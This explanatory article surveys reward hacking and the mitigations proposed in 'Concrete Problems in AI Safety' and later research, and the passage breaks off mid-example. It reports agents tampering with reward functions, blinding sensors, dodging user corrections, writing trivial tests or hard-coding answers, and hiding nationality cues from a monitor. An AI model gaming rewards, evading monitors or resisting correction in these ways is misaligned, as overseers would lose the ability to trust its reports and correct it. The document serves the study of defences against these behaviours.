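# Reward Hacking Mitigations in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety": Model Lookahead and Others

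## What did the 2016 paper propose against reward hacking?

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine learning system a high score without serving its designers' purpose. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sketched ten ways to prevent or limit it. The paper listed reward hacking among five practical research problems, along with harmful side effects, objectives that are impractical to check often, dangerous experiments during learning, and mistakes in unfamiliar surroundings. The group wanted problems that researchers could study on real machine learning systems, because most earlier discussion of AI risk had been "very hypothetical and speculative", as Olah wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016) when the paper was released.

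The discussion of reward hacking mostly concerns reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward it can expect over time. The reward is computed by a reward function, a rule or program that scores what happens. Designers write this function to stand for something they want, such as a clean office, but it seldom captures everything they want. Training optimizes only the observed reward, which is the number the agent actually receives. The intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward function did capture everything the designers wanted.

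Amodei and colleagues illustrate the difference between observed and intended reward with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot earns reward for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes. If it earns reward for cleaning messes, it can make some and clean them up. It might also cover a mess with material it can't see through, or hide when people are around so that they can't tell it about new types of mess. Each of these raises the observed reward but not the intended reward. For the agent, each is a "valid strategy like any other". More training doesn't help, because the objective is wrong and would produce bad results even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The later *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* uses the term "reward hacking" just as broadly, for any high reward that an AI gets without following its developer's intent. This includes sycophancy, a chatbot's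 habit of telling users what they like to hear.

The robot that makes messes so it can clean them up exploits a flawed reward function, which rewards cleaning exactly as its designers wrote it to. A robot that rewired the device that counts its score would be engaged in reward tampering, also called wireheading, which means changing the reward function itself or the information that reaches it. The robot with its eyes shut is a case of input tampering, because its reward function is intact but receives false information. A designer can in principle fix an exploit by writing a better reward function, but no reward function, however good, helps once the agent replaces it. Amodei and colleagues instead treat the closed eyes as a problem of imperfect perception and use the word wireheading only for attacks on the machinery that computes the reward.

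### Six causes

One could put each of these failures down to a careless designer who should have picked a better objective. Amodei and colleagues reply that similar failures turn up in fields with little in common. A genetic algorithm, which improves designs by mutation and selection, had the task of producing a circuit that keeps time; it produced a radio that picked up the emissions of a nearby PC. Advertising systems and video game agents supply other cases. The paper traces them to six general causes:

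- Partially observed goals: the task is to bring about some state of the world, but the agent can confirm that state only through imperfect senses, so designers end up rewarding what the robot sees.
- Complicated systems: the more complex an agent and its available strategies, the more likely it is that some bug opens a way to the reward.
- Abstract rewards: a reward for an abstract concept may need a neural network to recognise the concept, and unusual inputs can fool such a network.
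- Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it under strong optimisation, as when a robot that earns reward for using bleach pours the bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops: one component of the objective amplifies itself until it drowns out the rest, as when an ad system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular still.
- Environmental embedding: something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and an agent with a wide enough range of action can tamper with it.

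These sources of reward hacking overlap, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls feedback loops a special case of Goodhart's law. The paper describes environmental embedding as particularly hard to deal with, and as most worrying when a human supplies the reward, because the agent then has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

When an agent can only partially observe its goal, it is always possible in theory to write a reward function over its actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective. The function replaces the unknown state of the world with a belief state, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent has done and seen. A robot that noticed a coffee spill and then shut its eyes would keep losing reward, because the spill is probably still there. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes such a function as prohibitively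 hard to use in practice, since it often has to keep track of long and complicated dependencies.

### Ten proposals

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" presents its proposals as preliminary ideas and explicitly ties only some of them to a cause. For example, it pairs counterexample resistance with abstract rewards, and reward pretraining with feedback loops and environmental embedding. The other pairings in the table are inferred from how each proposal would work.

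| Proposal | Idea | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | The reward function becomes an agent itself and looks for situations that the first agent rates highly and a human would not. | Partially observed goals, abstract rewards |
| Model lookahead | Reward depends on the future states that the agent's model predicts, so that a plan to replace the reward function already costs reward. | Environmental embedding |
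| Adversarial blinding | Training hides from the agent how its reward comes about. | Environmental embedding, complicated systems |
| Careful engineering | Proofs, tests and isolation remove bugs or put the reward out of reach. | Complicated systems |
| Reward capping | A ceiling limits how much reward the agent can collect. | Extreme payoffs, whatever their cause |
| Counterexample resistance | Designers harden the learned parts of a system against inputs that fool them. | Abstract rewards |
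| Multiple rewards | Several reward functions score the same behaviour, so that a flaw in one may count for less. | Goodhart's law, complicated systems |
| Reward pretraining | Designers train the reward function in advance and then freeze it. | Feedback loops, environmental embedding |
| Variable indifference | The agent optimises some variables and does not try to influence others. | Environmental embedding |
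| Tripwires | Designers plant a weakness, watch it, and stop an agent that exploits it. | None in particular; they detect hacking |

Careful engineering is the most conventional of the ten proposals. It addresses bugs such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data into a stretch of memory than fits there and overwrites whatever is next to it. An agent that found an overflow in its reward function might give itself an enormous score. Amodei and colleagues recommend formal verification (a mathematical proof that code meets its specification), practical testing, and a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that would isolate the agent from its reward signal. They concede that, as in ordinary software, these methods won't catch every bug. They hope engineers could at least build a small, highly reliable "core" agent to keep the rest of the system reasonable, but they give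 no design for one. Even bug-free code can compute a badly chosen reward, such as one that leads a robot to make messes in order to clean them.

Adversarial blinding limits what the agent knows. In a common version of the technique, a second network is trained to predict some variable from the first network's internal state, and training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds. The first network gradually discards the information. The aim is to remove the mutual information between the agent and the variable, I(X; Y), which is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. It is zero exactly when X reveals nothing about Y. If Y is how the reward is generated, the agent has no information on which to base an attack. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" compares this to cross-validation, in which a statistician judges a model on data that was not used to fit it.

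*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* mentions no drawback of blinding, except that designers may have to penalize mutual information rather than remove it completely. Another fairly obvious drawback is that blinding doesn't stop an agent from learning hacks it finds by accident. A robot that happens to shut its eyes and gets rewarded for it will learn to do so again, without understanding why it works. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, hacks in older systems were usually accidents like this, found while agents tried out behaviours at random. More recent language models often reason about how their evaluators will judge them and deliberately act to get a high score. Blinding seems better suited to deliberate hacks than to accidental ones, but a model that can reason about its graders can presumably also work out much of what its designers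 try to hide.

If a reward function keeps learning while the agent acts, the agent's behaviour affects what the function learns, and the agent could steer it towards generous scores. Reward pretraining avoids this by training the function beforehand, away from the agent, and then keeping it unchanged. Designers can train it on examples of states labelled with the reward each deserves, or they can use inverse reinforcement learning, which takes records of behaviour and infers which reward would make that behaviour sensible. Both methods produce a reward model, a reward function learned from data instead of written by a programmer.

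"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that a frozen reward function can learn nothing more, and that this may create other vulnerabilities. One follows from the paper's own list of causes of reward hacking, which includes abstract rewards. A reward model that covers a very large space of situations may return pathologically high values for some of them, and if the agent finds one after the model is frozen, nobody can correct the error. Pretraining thus protects against feedback loops but may make the problem of abstract rewards worse. It also doesn't protect the model's inputs, since a robot with a fixed reward model can still raise its reward by closing its eyes.

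Variable indifference is more of a goal than a method. The agent should maximise reward without trying to change the reward function or manipulate the people around it. Amodei and colleagues imagine routing optimisation pressure around certain parts of the environment. They don't say how to do this, but they suspect it is connected to counterfactual reasoning (reasoning about what would have happened otherwise) and to the problem of side effects, and they think a real solution would be useful throughout AI safety. They acknowledge that the variable designers mark as off limits has to be the thing they care about, not a stand-in for it. For example, a cleaning robot made indifferent to what its supervisor writes in a weekly report might still try to influence what the supervisor believes.

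### The authors' verdict and the delusion box

Amodei and colleagues wrote that fully solving reward hacking "seems very difficult", but they thought their proposals could ease it and that researchers might scale them up or combine them into something more robust. Work on reward hacking had been mostly theoretical until then, so they also asked for experiments that provoke it and test remedies.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests an experiment based on the delusion box, an idea from earlier theoretical work. The box sits between a simulated world and the agent's senses and lets the agent alter what it perceives. The agent can work on its task or use the box to make its reward look high whatever happens outside. Standard reinforcement learning agents use the box this way. Because the world is simulated, the experimenter can measure the gap between the intended reward and the observed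 one, which is rarely possible in a real setting such as an office.

A researcher can attach a delusion box to any reinforcement learning environment, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes environments where the means of self-deception are part of the ordinary dynamics as more valuable. For example, a physics simulation might be rich enough for an agent to alter the light waves around it. A designer can't simply forbid cheating in such an environment, because no single action is marked as cheating. A learning method would succeed if it kept achieving goals in the outside world across a wide range of these environments without being fooled by their delusions.

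Much of this was preparation for later systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) acknowledged that the problems might not occur in the relatively simple systems of the day, or that engineers could correct them without much harm. It predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) describes models' behaviour as substantially worse and more sophisticated with scale, and cites a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case of egregious misalignment. This is one researcher's informal judgement, but it agrees with the 2016 prediction.

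### Rob Miles's videos

Rob Miles, a science communicator who focuses on AI safety (Clearer Thinking, *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)*, 2021), has explained the paper to a general audience on YouTube. He covered it in a nine-minute episode of Computerphile, the channel where he first made videos, on 16 June 2017 (TheTVDB, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety (Paper)*, 2020), about a year after the paper came out. He also made a series about the paper, with videos on reward hacking, scalable supervision and safe exploration. His own channel had 145,000 subscribers by November 2023, according to the podcast episode *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*.

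Part 3.5 of the series, "Reward Hacking Reloaded", covers Goodhart's law, partially observed goals and wireheading, which are about half of the causes of reward hacking listed in the paper. Part 4, "What Can We Do About Reward Hacking?", covers remedies. According to its description, it presents three approaches, while the paper has ten.

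## How does model lookahead discourage an agent from tampering with its reward?

Model-based reinforcement learning agents use a model of the world to predict where a sequence of actions would lead before they act. For these agents, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes model lookahead, in which the agent gets reward for the future states it anticipates instead of its current state. Once an agent has overwritten its reward function, the new function supplies the reward, so the old one can't penalize the change. While the agent is still planning, however, the old function is in force and can give the plan a low score. The paper compares this to addiction. A person would probably enjoy an addictive drug once they were taking it, but may not want to become an addict.

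This short proposal can be read in two ways. Designers could penalise any plan they recognise as tampering, or they could use the current reward function to score the whole predicted future. In the second case, the agent would reject a plan to tamper whenever it leads to a future that the current function rates as bad, even if nobody recognises the plan as tampering.

A penalty for tampering needs a definition of tampering. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) noted in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that some changes an agent makes to itself are useful, such as rewriting its code to run faster. A rule that allowed only these changes could be hard to write. They also proved that such a rule is unnecessary if the agent foresees the effects of its changes and judges the future by its current goals.

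### Scoring the future with today's reward function

The formal version of this idea is current-reward optimisation, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed in detail. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t and Θₜ the reward function in force at that time, so that the agent receives the reward R(Sₜ; Θₜ). At time k, a standard agent chooses the plan with the highest expected value of

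R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last time step. The agent can raise this sum by improving the states or by changing the reward functions. A current-reward agent maximises a slightly different sum:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Only Θₖ appears here, and it is already settled when the agent acts at time k. Nothing the agent does afterwards can change it.

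Suppose an agent earns +1 for each diamond it delivers and −1 for each rock, and flipping a switch changes the value of a rock to +1. With one diamond and two rocks available, a standard agent flips the switch and delivers everything, for a total of 3. A current-reward agent scores the same plan with the reward function it has before flipping the switch and gets 1 − 2 = −1, which is worse than the +1 for delivering the diamond alone. The plan scores lower only because it delivers the two rocks, as flipping the switch carries no penalty itself.

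The idea predates the 2016 list of proposals. According to Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, while designing "Gödel machines", programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to have the program judge simulated futures by its current reward function. Daniel Dewey discussed a similar method in 2011. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proved that an agent of this kind has at least one optimal policy that never modifies the agent. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger result, that under every optimal policy the agent keeps acting well by its original goals, whatever changes it makes to itself. This result is more useful for safety because it rules out bad outcomes instead of showing that a good one exists.

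One example is a chess program that types its moves into a text interface and discovers a bug that lets one command replace its goal with a function that returns the maximum score in every situation. If the program values each future moment by the goal it will have then, typing the command is the best possible move. If it uses its present goal and predicts its own later play, it doesn't type the command, because afterwards it would have no reason to play well and would win fewer games.

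Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the method in a gridworld, a simple simulation in which an agent moves between squares. As in the puzzle game Baba Is You, words on the grid set the rules and could be pushed around. The user wanted the agent to collect diamonds, but the grid had more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the word that defined the reward and then collect rocks. The current-reward agent left the word where it was. It received less observed reward but did much better at collecting diamonds. The method requires the agent to have query access to its reward function, meaning that it can find out how the function would score a situation that hasn't happened. An ordinary agent only receives a number for the situation it is in.

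### Resisting or accepting correction

Protecting the current reward function is desirable only if that function is correct. The 2021 paper describes a gridworld where the reward function starts out wrong. The agent earns reward for rocks, but the user wants diamonds. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the reward function. Two other squares let the agent flip the value of a rock or a diamond between −1 and +1. An ideal standard agent would set both values to +1 and collect everything.

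A current-reward agent's behavior depends on how it predicts its own later actions. If it foresees that a corrected reward function would lead it to collect diamonds, which is a bad future by its present function, it walks around the user to avoid the correction and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as if its present reward function would guide all its later actions, meeting the user makes no difference to the plan's score, so the agent has no reason to make a detour. It crosses the user's square, receives the correction, and from then on plans with the new function and gathers diamonds. These results are derivations of what an optimal agent would do, and Everitt and colleagues did not train agents to check them.

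An agent that ignores future changes may carry rocks to the goal for a while and then, after a correction, carry them out again. The 2016 paper also discusses this type of agent and raises the concern that it might damage itself by accident, since harm to its own decision-making doesn't lower its plan's score. According to the 2021 paper, designers choosing whether an agent should ignore future changes have to decide if it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let users change it. They may also make this choice without noticing when they pick a learning algorithm. Earlier analyses of two common algorithms suggest that some variants of SARSA naturally take future changes into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

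The designer could avoid the dilemma by having the agent treat the user's corrections as evidence about the intended reward, which it then tries to maximise. In the gridworld, this agent would go to the user as soon as possible. But it benefits from any information about what the user wants, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate the user to get it. The designer also has to specify in advance how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants, and a mistake there could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction.

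### Assumptions and false information

The claim that a current-reward agent has no incentive to alter its reward function depends on assumptions about that function:

- It is private, so it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could read it, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- It is state-based, so it scores the state of the world and pays no attention to which reward function will be in force later.
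- It is uninformative, so its contents reveal nothing about how the world will develop. Otherwise an agent that foresees changes might tamper with the function just to learn something from the user's reaction. An agent that ignores future changes doesn't need this assumption.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions may not fully hold in many settings.

Input tampering is a problem even when these assumptions hold. The formula scores Sₜ, the true state of the world, but real reward functions work from sensor readings. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can in effect tape small pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It correctly predicts that the camera will then show diamonds everywhere, and the current, unmodified reward function gives those predicted images a high score, so an agent using lookahead will choose this plan.

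Hibbard's remedy was to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations, as in the coffee spill example. For this to work, the reward function must interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent must have no incentive to distort the model that produces them. Observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is done, or the agent's beliefs about it won't be reliable. Neither version of lookahead helps with a badly chosen reward.

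### A test on learning agents

Most learning agents have no reward function they can query and must infer from experience what earns reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, adapted current-reward optimisation to such agents by applying it to what the agent learns, not to the actions it plans. Their method treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's values:

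1. The agent starts with a stock of experience that contains no hacking. From this it learns a reward model, as well as a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come.
2. When a new experience brings roughly the reward that the model predicted, the agent stores it and learns from it as usual.
3. When the reward is a surprise, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
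4. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both with the original agent's current reward model and value function. If the copy that learned from the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience.

In the Box Moving task, for example, the agent should push a box upwards, but a square at the bottom gives a misleading bonus of +5. A copy of the agent trained on the bonus keeps returning to that square and moves the box down. The current reward model was not trained on the bonus, so it gives this behaviour a low score, and the agent never learns from the experience. The agent still learns from experiences that make it better at behaviour that the model already scores highly.

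Opryshko and colleagues also derived a guarantee. If the current estimate of a policy's total reward is always within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can leave the trained copy at most 2ε worse than the copy without it. However, nothing ensures that ε is small, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how accurate the agent's initial idea of the task is.

The tests covered four gridworlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds per task. One robot arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding its tip in a small region for 15 steps. In a version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changed the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The standard learning algorithms hacked their rewards. By the end of training, agents using the new method performed comparably to agents trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. Training took 1.8 times as long for the robot arm and 4.2 times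 as long for a running robot modelled on a cheetah.

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a simpler method that did nearly as well. They froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from every experience, using the model's predictions in place of the observed rewards. This is close to the reward pretraining in the 2016 list, and it matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed badly in a task where a forbidden shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, with nine of ten runs ending below the worst run of the agent trained on the true reward. It also failed in a tomato-watering task, but that comparison was unfair because only the full method had an accurate model of the world. The clearest evidence that comparing two futures helps therefore comes from the supervisor task alone.

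In Box Moving, the researchers also tried keeping the suspicious experiences and replacing their rewards with a large penalty, but this worked less well than discarding them. The penalised experiences piled up in the agent's memory and discouraged hacking in the simulated copies too. As a result, the forecasts no longer showed what a new hack would lead to, which made later hacks harder to detect.

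The method depends heavily on its initial training. Without any, it did no better than the standard algorithm, although in Box Moving 300 training steps were enough for all ten seeds. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected the initial data in versions of the tasks with the hack removed, which a designer can build only after identifying the hack. For the robots, data from random movements was enough, because those movements were unlikely to trigger the bonus.

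The forecasts also need a sound model of the world. In the tomato task, a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato, and the method worked only with a world model that tracked the real tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues used the simulator to play out the copies in every task, and tried a learned world model only in Box Moving, where it worked. Finally, the method can't prevent bad behavior that the current reward model already scores highly. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and collect boosts instead of finishing the course. If the reward model gives boosts a high score, a plan to collect them forever passes the test.

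### Foresight from an overseer

The methods above rely on the agent's own predictions, and a capable planner may find strategies that its designers don't understand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead take the foresight from an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent in state s chooses the action a that maximises its immediate reward plus the reward it expects later. A MONA agent maximises

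rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future. No later reward enters the sum. The agent thus gains nothing from preparing a hack that pays off several steps later, unless the overseer also approves of the preparation. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the hack; it is enough that the preparatory step doesn't look useful.

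In one experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The dataset had 649 training problems and 500 evaluation problems. In the first step, the model earned reward for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem well. In the second, its reward depended on the share of its own tests that the code passed. Over ten random seeds, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer. Its observed reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA received the same reward signals but earned less observed reward and wrote better code. The set-up was somewhat artificial because the researchers told Gemini, which was already good at such problems, to act as a bad programmer to leave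 room for improvement.

The sensor experiment used a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, and each remaining step deducted 0.01. The episode ended when a camera detected a box going in, so the intended behaviour earned about 1 point. An agent that first blocked the camera with a box could push in both and earn almost twice as much. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. With a neural network instead of exact calculation, ordinary training produced the hack in two of three trials. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this contrast between ordinary training and MONA using the published code.

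The overseer in this experiment was unusually good, since the approval scores came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added a lot of noise to the scores, the agent had to plan over more steps to do the task well. Planning further ahead also made the hack more likely, so an overseer with poor foresight narrows the range of planning lengths at which the method is both safe and useful.

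Approval must also be based on predicted rather than observed results. In a third experiment, a language model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, which a monitor did not detect. MONA prevented this as long as approval came from judging the summary itself. When the researchers instead based approval on the decisions a frozen copy of the model made from the summary, the hints returned.

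MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply, and an agent can mislead its overseer about its current action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. They also expect performance to suffer, because an agent trained this way is unlikely to learn good strategies that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Their example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first thought was a blunder.

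## Can the reward itself be made harder to exploit?

Model lookahead protects whatever reward function an agent already has, even a bad one. Four of the 2016 proposals are meant to make the reward function itself harder to game: adversarial reward functions, counterexample resistance, multiple rewards and reward capping.

### Training against an adversary

Amodei and colleagues describe an ordinary reward function as a static object that can't respond when a capable agent tries to game it. An adversarial reward function would be a second agent that looks for exploits and uses human labels to confirm them.

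The checking agent has to be more powerful than the agent it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense" that the paper doesn't define. One reason is that both agents search the same space of behaviour, and any exploit the checker misses still earns reward. Training reinforces those exploits, so an agent trained against a weak checker learns to fool it.

The usual method for counterexample resistance is adversarial training, in which researchers build inputs that fool a neural network, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Amodei and colleagues warn that this covers only some kinds of reward hacking. For example, if a robot shuts its eyes, its reward model receives a black image and correctly detects no mess in it, so there is no classification error for adversarial training to fix.

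Later work has largely merged the two proposals, because a second agent can find the inputs that adversarial training needs. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that the 2016 paper never implemented its adversarial reward function, and that relying on human labels would be expensive and difficult. Their method, Adv-RM, replaces the human with a second reward model. They apply it to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of responses, and a language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

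In Adv-RM, an attacking language model learns to maximise

R₁ − λR₂,

where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack, R₂ is the score from the second reward model, and λ is a weight of about 10. The attacker earns this only if R₁ is higher than an ordinary response would get on average. It therefore looks for text that the target scores well and the second model scores very badly. The researchers add about 1,000 of these responses to the target's training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and retrain the target from scratch. After two rounds the attacks stopped working.

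In the attacks on three leading reward models, human judges agreed that the model had scored the worse response higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they examined. One model gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Language models trained on hardened reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on ordinary ones. In a synthetic test their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that hacking started later. The whole process took about three times as much computing as standard RLHF.

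*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar benefit with two Llama models. When the models were trained with hardened reward models, they drifted less from their starting point, and a language model acting as judge tended to prefer their responses. Increasing the adversarial training from medium to high strength did not significantly change those preferences.

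Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM misses errors that both of its reward models share. If both give a bad response a high score, the attacker is not rewarded for producing it, so the error stays in the target reward model.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the original idea of two competing agents. A language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model without being caught, while a small classifier called the Auditor learns to catch it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity, which contains more information than the final score. On a set of high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine responses an average of 0.91 and exploits 0.89, while the Auditor gave genuine responses 0.89 and exploits 0.21.

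Once the Auditor is trained, a new language model trains on the reward R × A^γ, where R is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine, and γ sets how severe the reduction is. One test used programming tasks that a model could game by hard-coding the expected outputs or changing the tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Gamed the tests | Solved the task |
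|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor did best on both measures, but the model still gamed the tests almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

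The experiments also help explain what might make a checker "more powerful". Auditors with 5 to 10 million parameters detected exploits poorly. Detecting excessive length took about 25 million parameters, and detecting gamed tests took about 50 million. Even 50 million is far fewer than the 8 billion in a language model, so the Auditor's advantage seems to come from its access to the reward model's internals, not from its size.

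Beigi and colleagues freeze the Auditor before the final training stage. They argue that it is robust because the Hacker was trained to evade it, while an ordinary language model is not. A model more capable than the Hacker might still evade it. The Auditor also needs training examples of the kind of exploit it is meant to detect. When trained only on sycophancy or only on excessive length, it detected gamed tests barely better than chance.

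### Several reward functions instead of one

Multiple rewards can be separate physical copies of one reward function or different proxies for the same goal. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining the scores by averaging them, taking the minimum, or using some other rule.

The rule for combining reward functions can affect whether an agent hacks. Suppose honest work gets 7, 7 and 7 from three reward functions, and a hack gets 10, 10 and 2. The hack has the higher mean, 7.3 against 7, but its minimum is 2, so an agent that maximises the minimum does the honest work. However, under this rule one mistaken low score can make a good response with scores of 9, 9 and 3 lose to a mediocre one with 4, 4 and 4.

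Neither rule helps against a hack that scores 10 on all three reward functions. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes this limit, since some bad behaviours may affect all the reward functions in the same way. A ceiling camera would expose a robot that shuts its eyes, but neither the camera nor the robot would see a mess under the rug.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied how often reward models share errors. They trained five language models from scratch, differing only in random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but often disagreed about the outputs of a language model trained with one of them as its reward. In one test, the researchers used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary summaries. Picks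 made by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for picks made by averaging the scores of five that shared a starting model and 90% for five with different starting models. Using the lowest of the five scores was worse overall than the alternatives, although the differences were small.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five hacks that no ensemble prevented, because every member rewarded them. For example, about 8% of the answers in the human preference data were lists, but after training with an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. They suggest that training moves a language model's outputs far from anything the reward models have seen, where the reward models all make the same error.

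Reward models from different developers can fail together too. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model to solve school mathematics problems, with four models judging its solutions. One judge was the model itself, and the others came from three other developers. The reward was the average log-probability that the judges assigned to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

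*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) explains why averaging helps at all. The closer a reward function is to the intended one on a model's original outputs, the more of the gain from training carries over to the intended reward, and averaging can bring it closer. But averaging only cancels errors that differ between members. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, quantify this. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

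J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Four real reward models turned out to be worth about 1.5. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and its mistakes look like errors that all four share.

They also proved that the judges' scores alone can't reveal a shared error. Three judges might all give a 10 because the work is excellent or because they all made the same mistake, so designers need an outside check on quality. In a small comparison, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by mean score gave a correct answer 10.0% of the time and choosing by minimum score 10.8%, a difference well within the noise. The model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the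 problems, so the test had little chance of detecting a modest advantage for either rule.

### A ceiling on reward

Without a cap on the reward, a strategy with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a reward of 1,000,000 is worth 1,000 on average, so an agent would choose it over a safe strategy worth 50. With a cap of 100, the gamble is worth only 0.1, so the agent would choose the safe strategy. A cap also limits what an agent can gain from a bug that writes an enormous number into its score, provided the agent can't also change the cap.

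Amodei and colleagues note that designers may need to cap the total reward, not just the reward per step. With a cap of 1 point per step, a hack that earns the maximum for 10,000 steps still collects 10,000 points. A cap of 100 on the total prevents this, but once the agent has earned 100 points, nothing it does afterwards changes its reward.

Capping the reward does not stop a cleaning robot from shutting its eyes to avoid seeing messes. The robot gets the same reward as it would for a clean office, so a cap low enough to remove that reward would also remove the reward for cleaning.

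Many rewards for language models already have a ceiling, and models hack them anyway. The four judges in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* gave a capped reward, because the logarithm of a probability can't be higher than zero. The share of tests passed in the MONA programming experiment is also capped, yet ordinary training taught a model to game it. Beigi and colleagues conclude that clipping high scores can't separate exploits from honest work. In one sample of high-scoring responses to programming tasks, they counted 303 exploits and 2 genuine solutions, with similar scores. Capping seems most useful against rare, enormous payoffs, but these hacks are common and their payoffs aren't enormous.

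### Is any fixed reward safe to optimise?

All these methods try to bring the observed reward closer to the intended one. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked how close it has to be. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Otherwise the pair is unhackable, and raising the observed reward can never lower the intended reward.

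Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room at 1 point. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, its reward and the owner's values form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot earns 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

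This changes if the robot can act at random. Compare these two policies:

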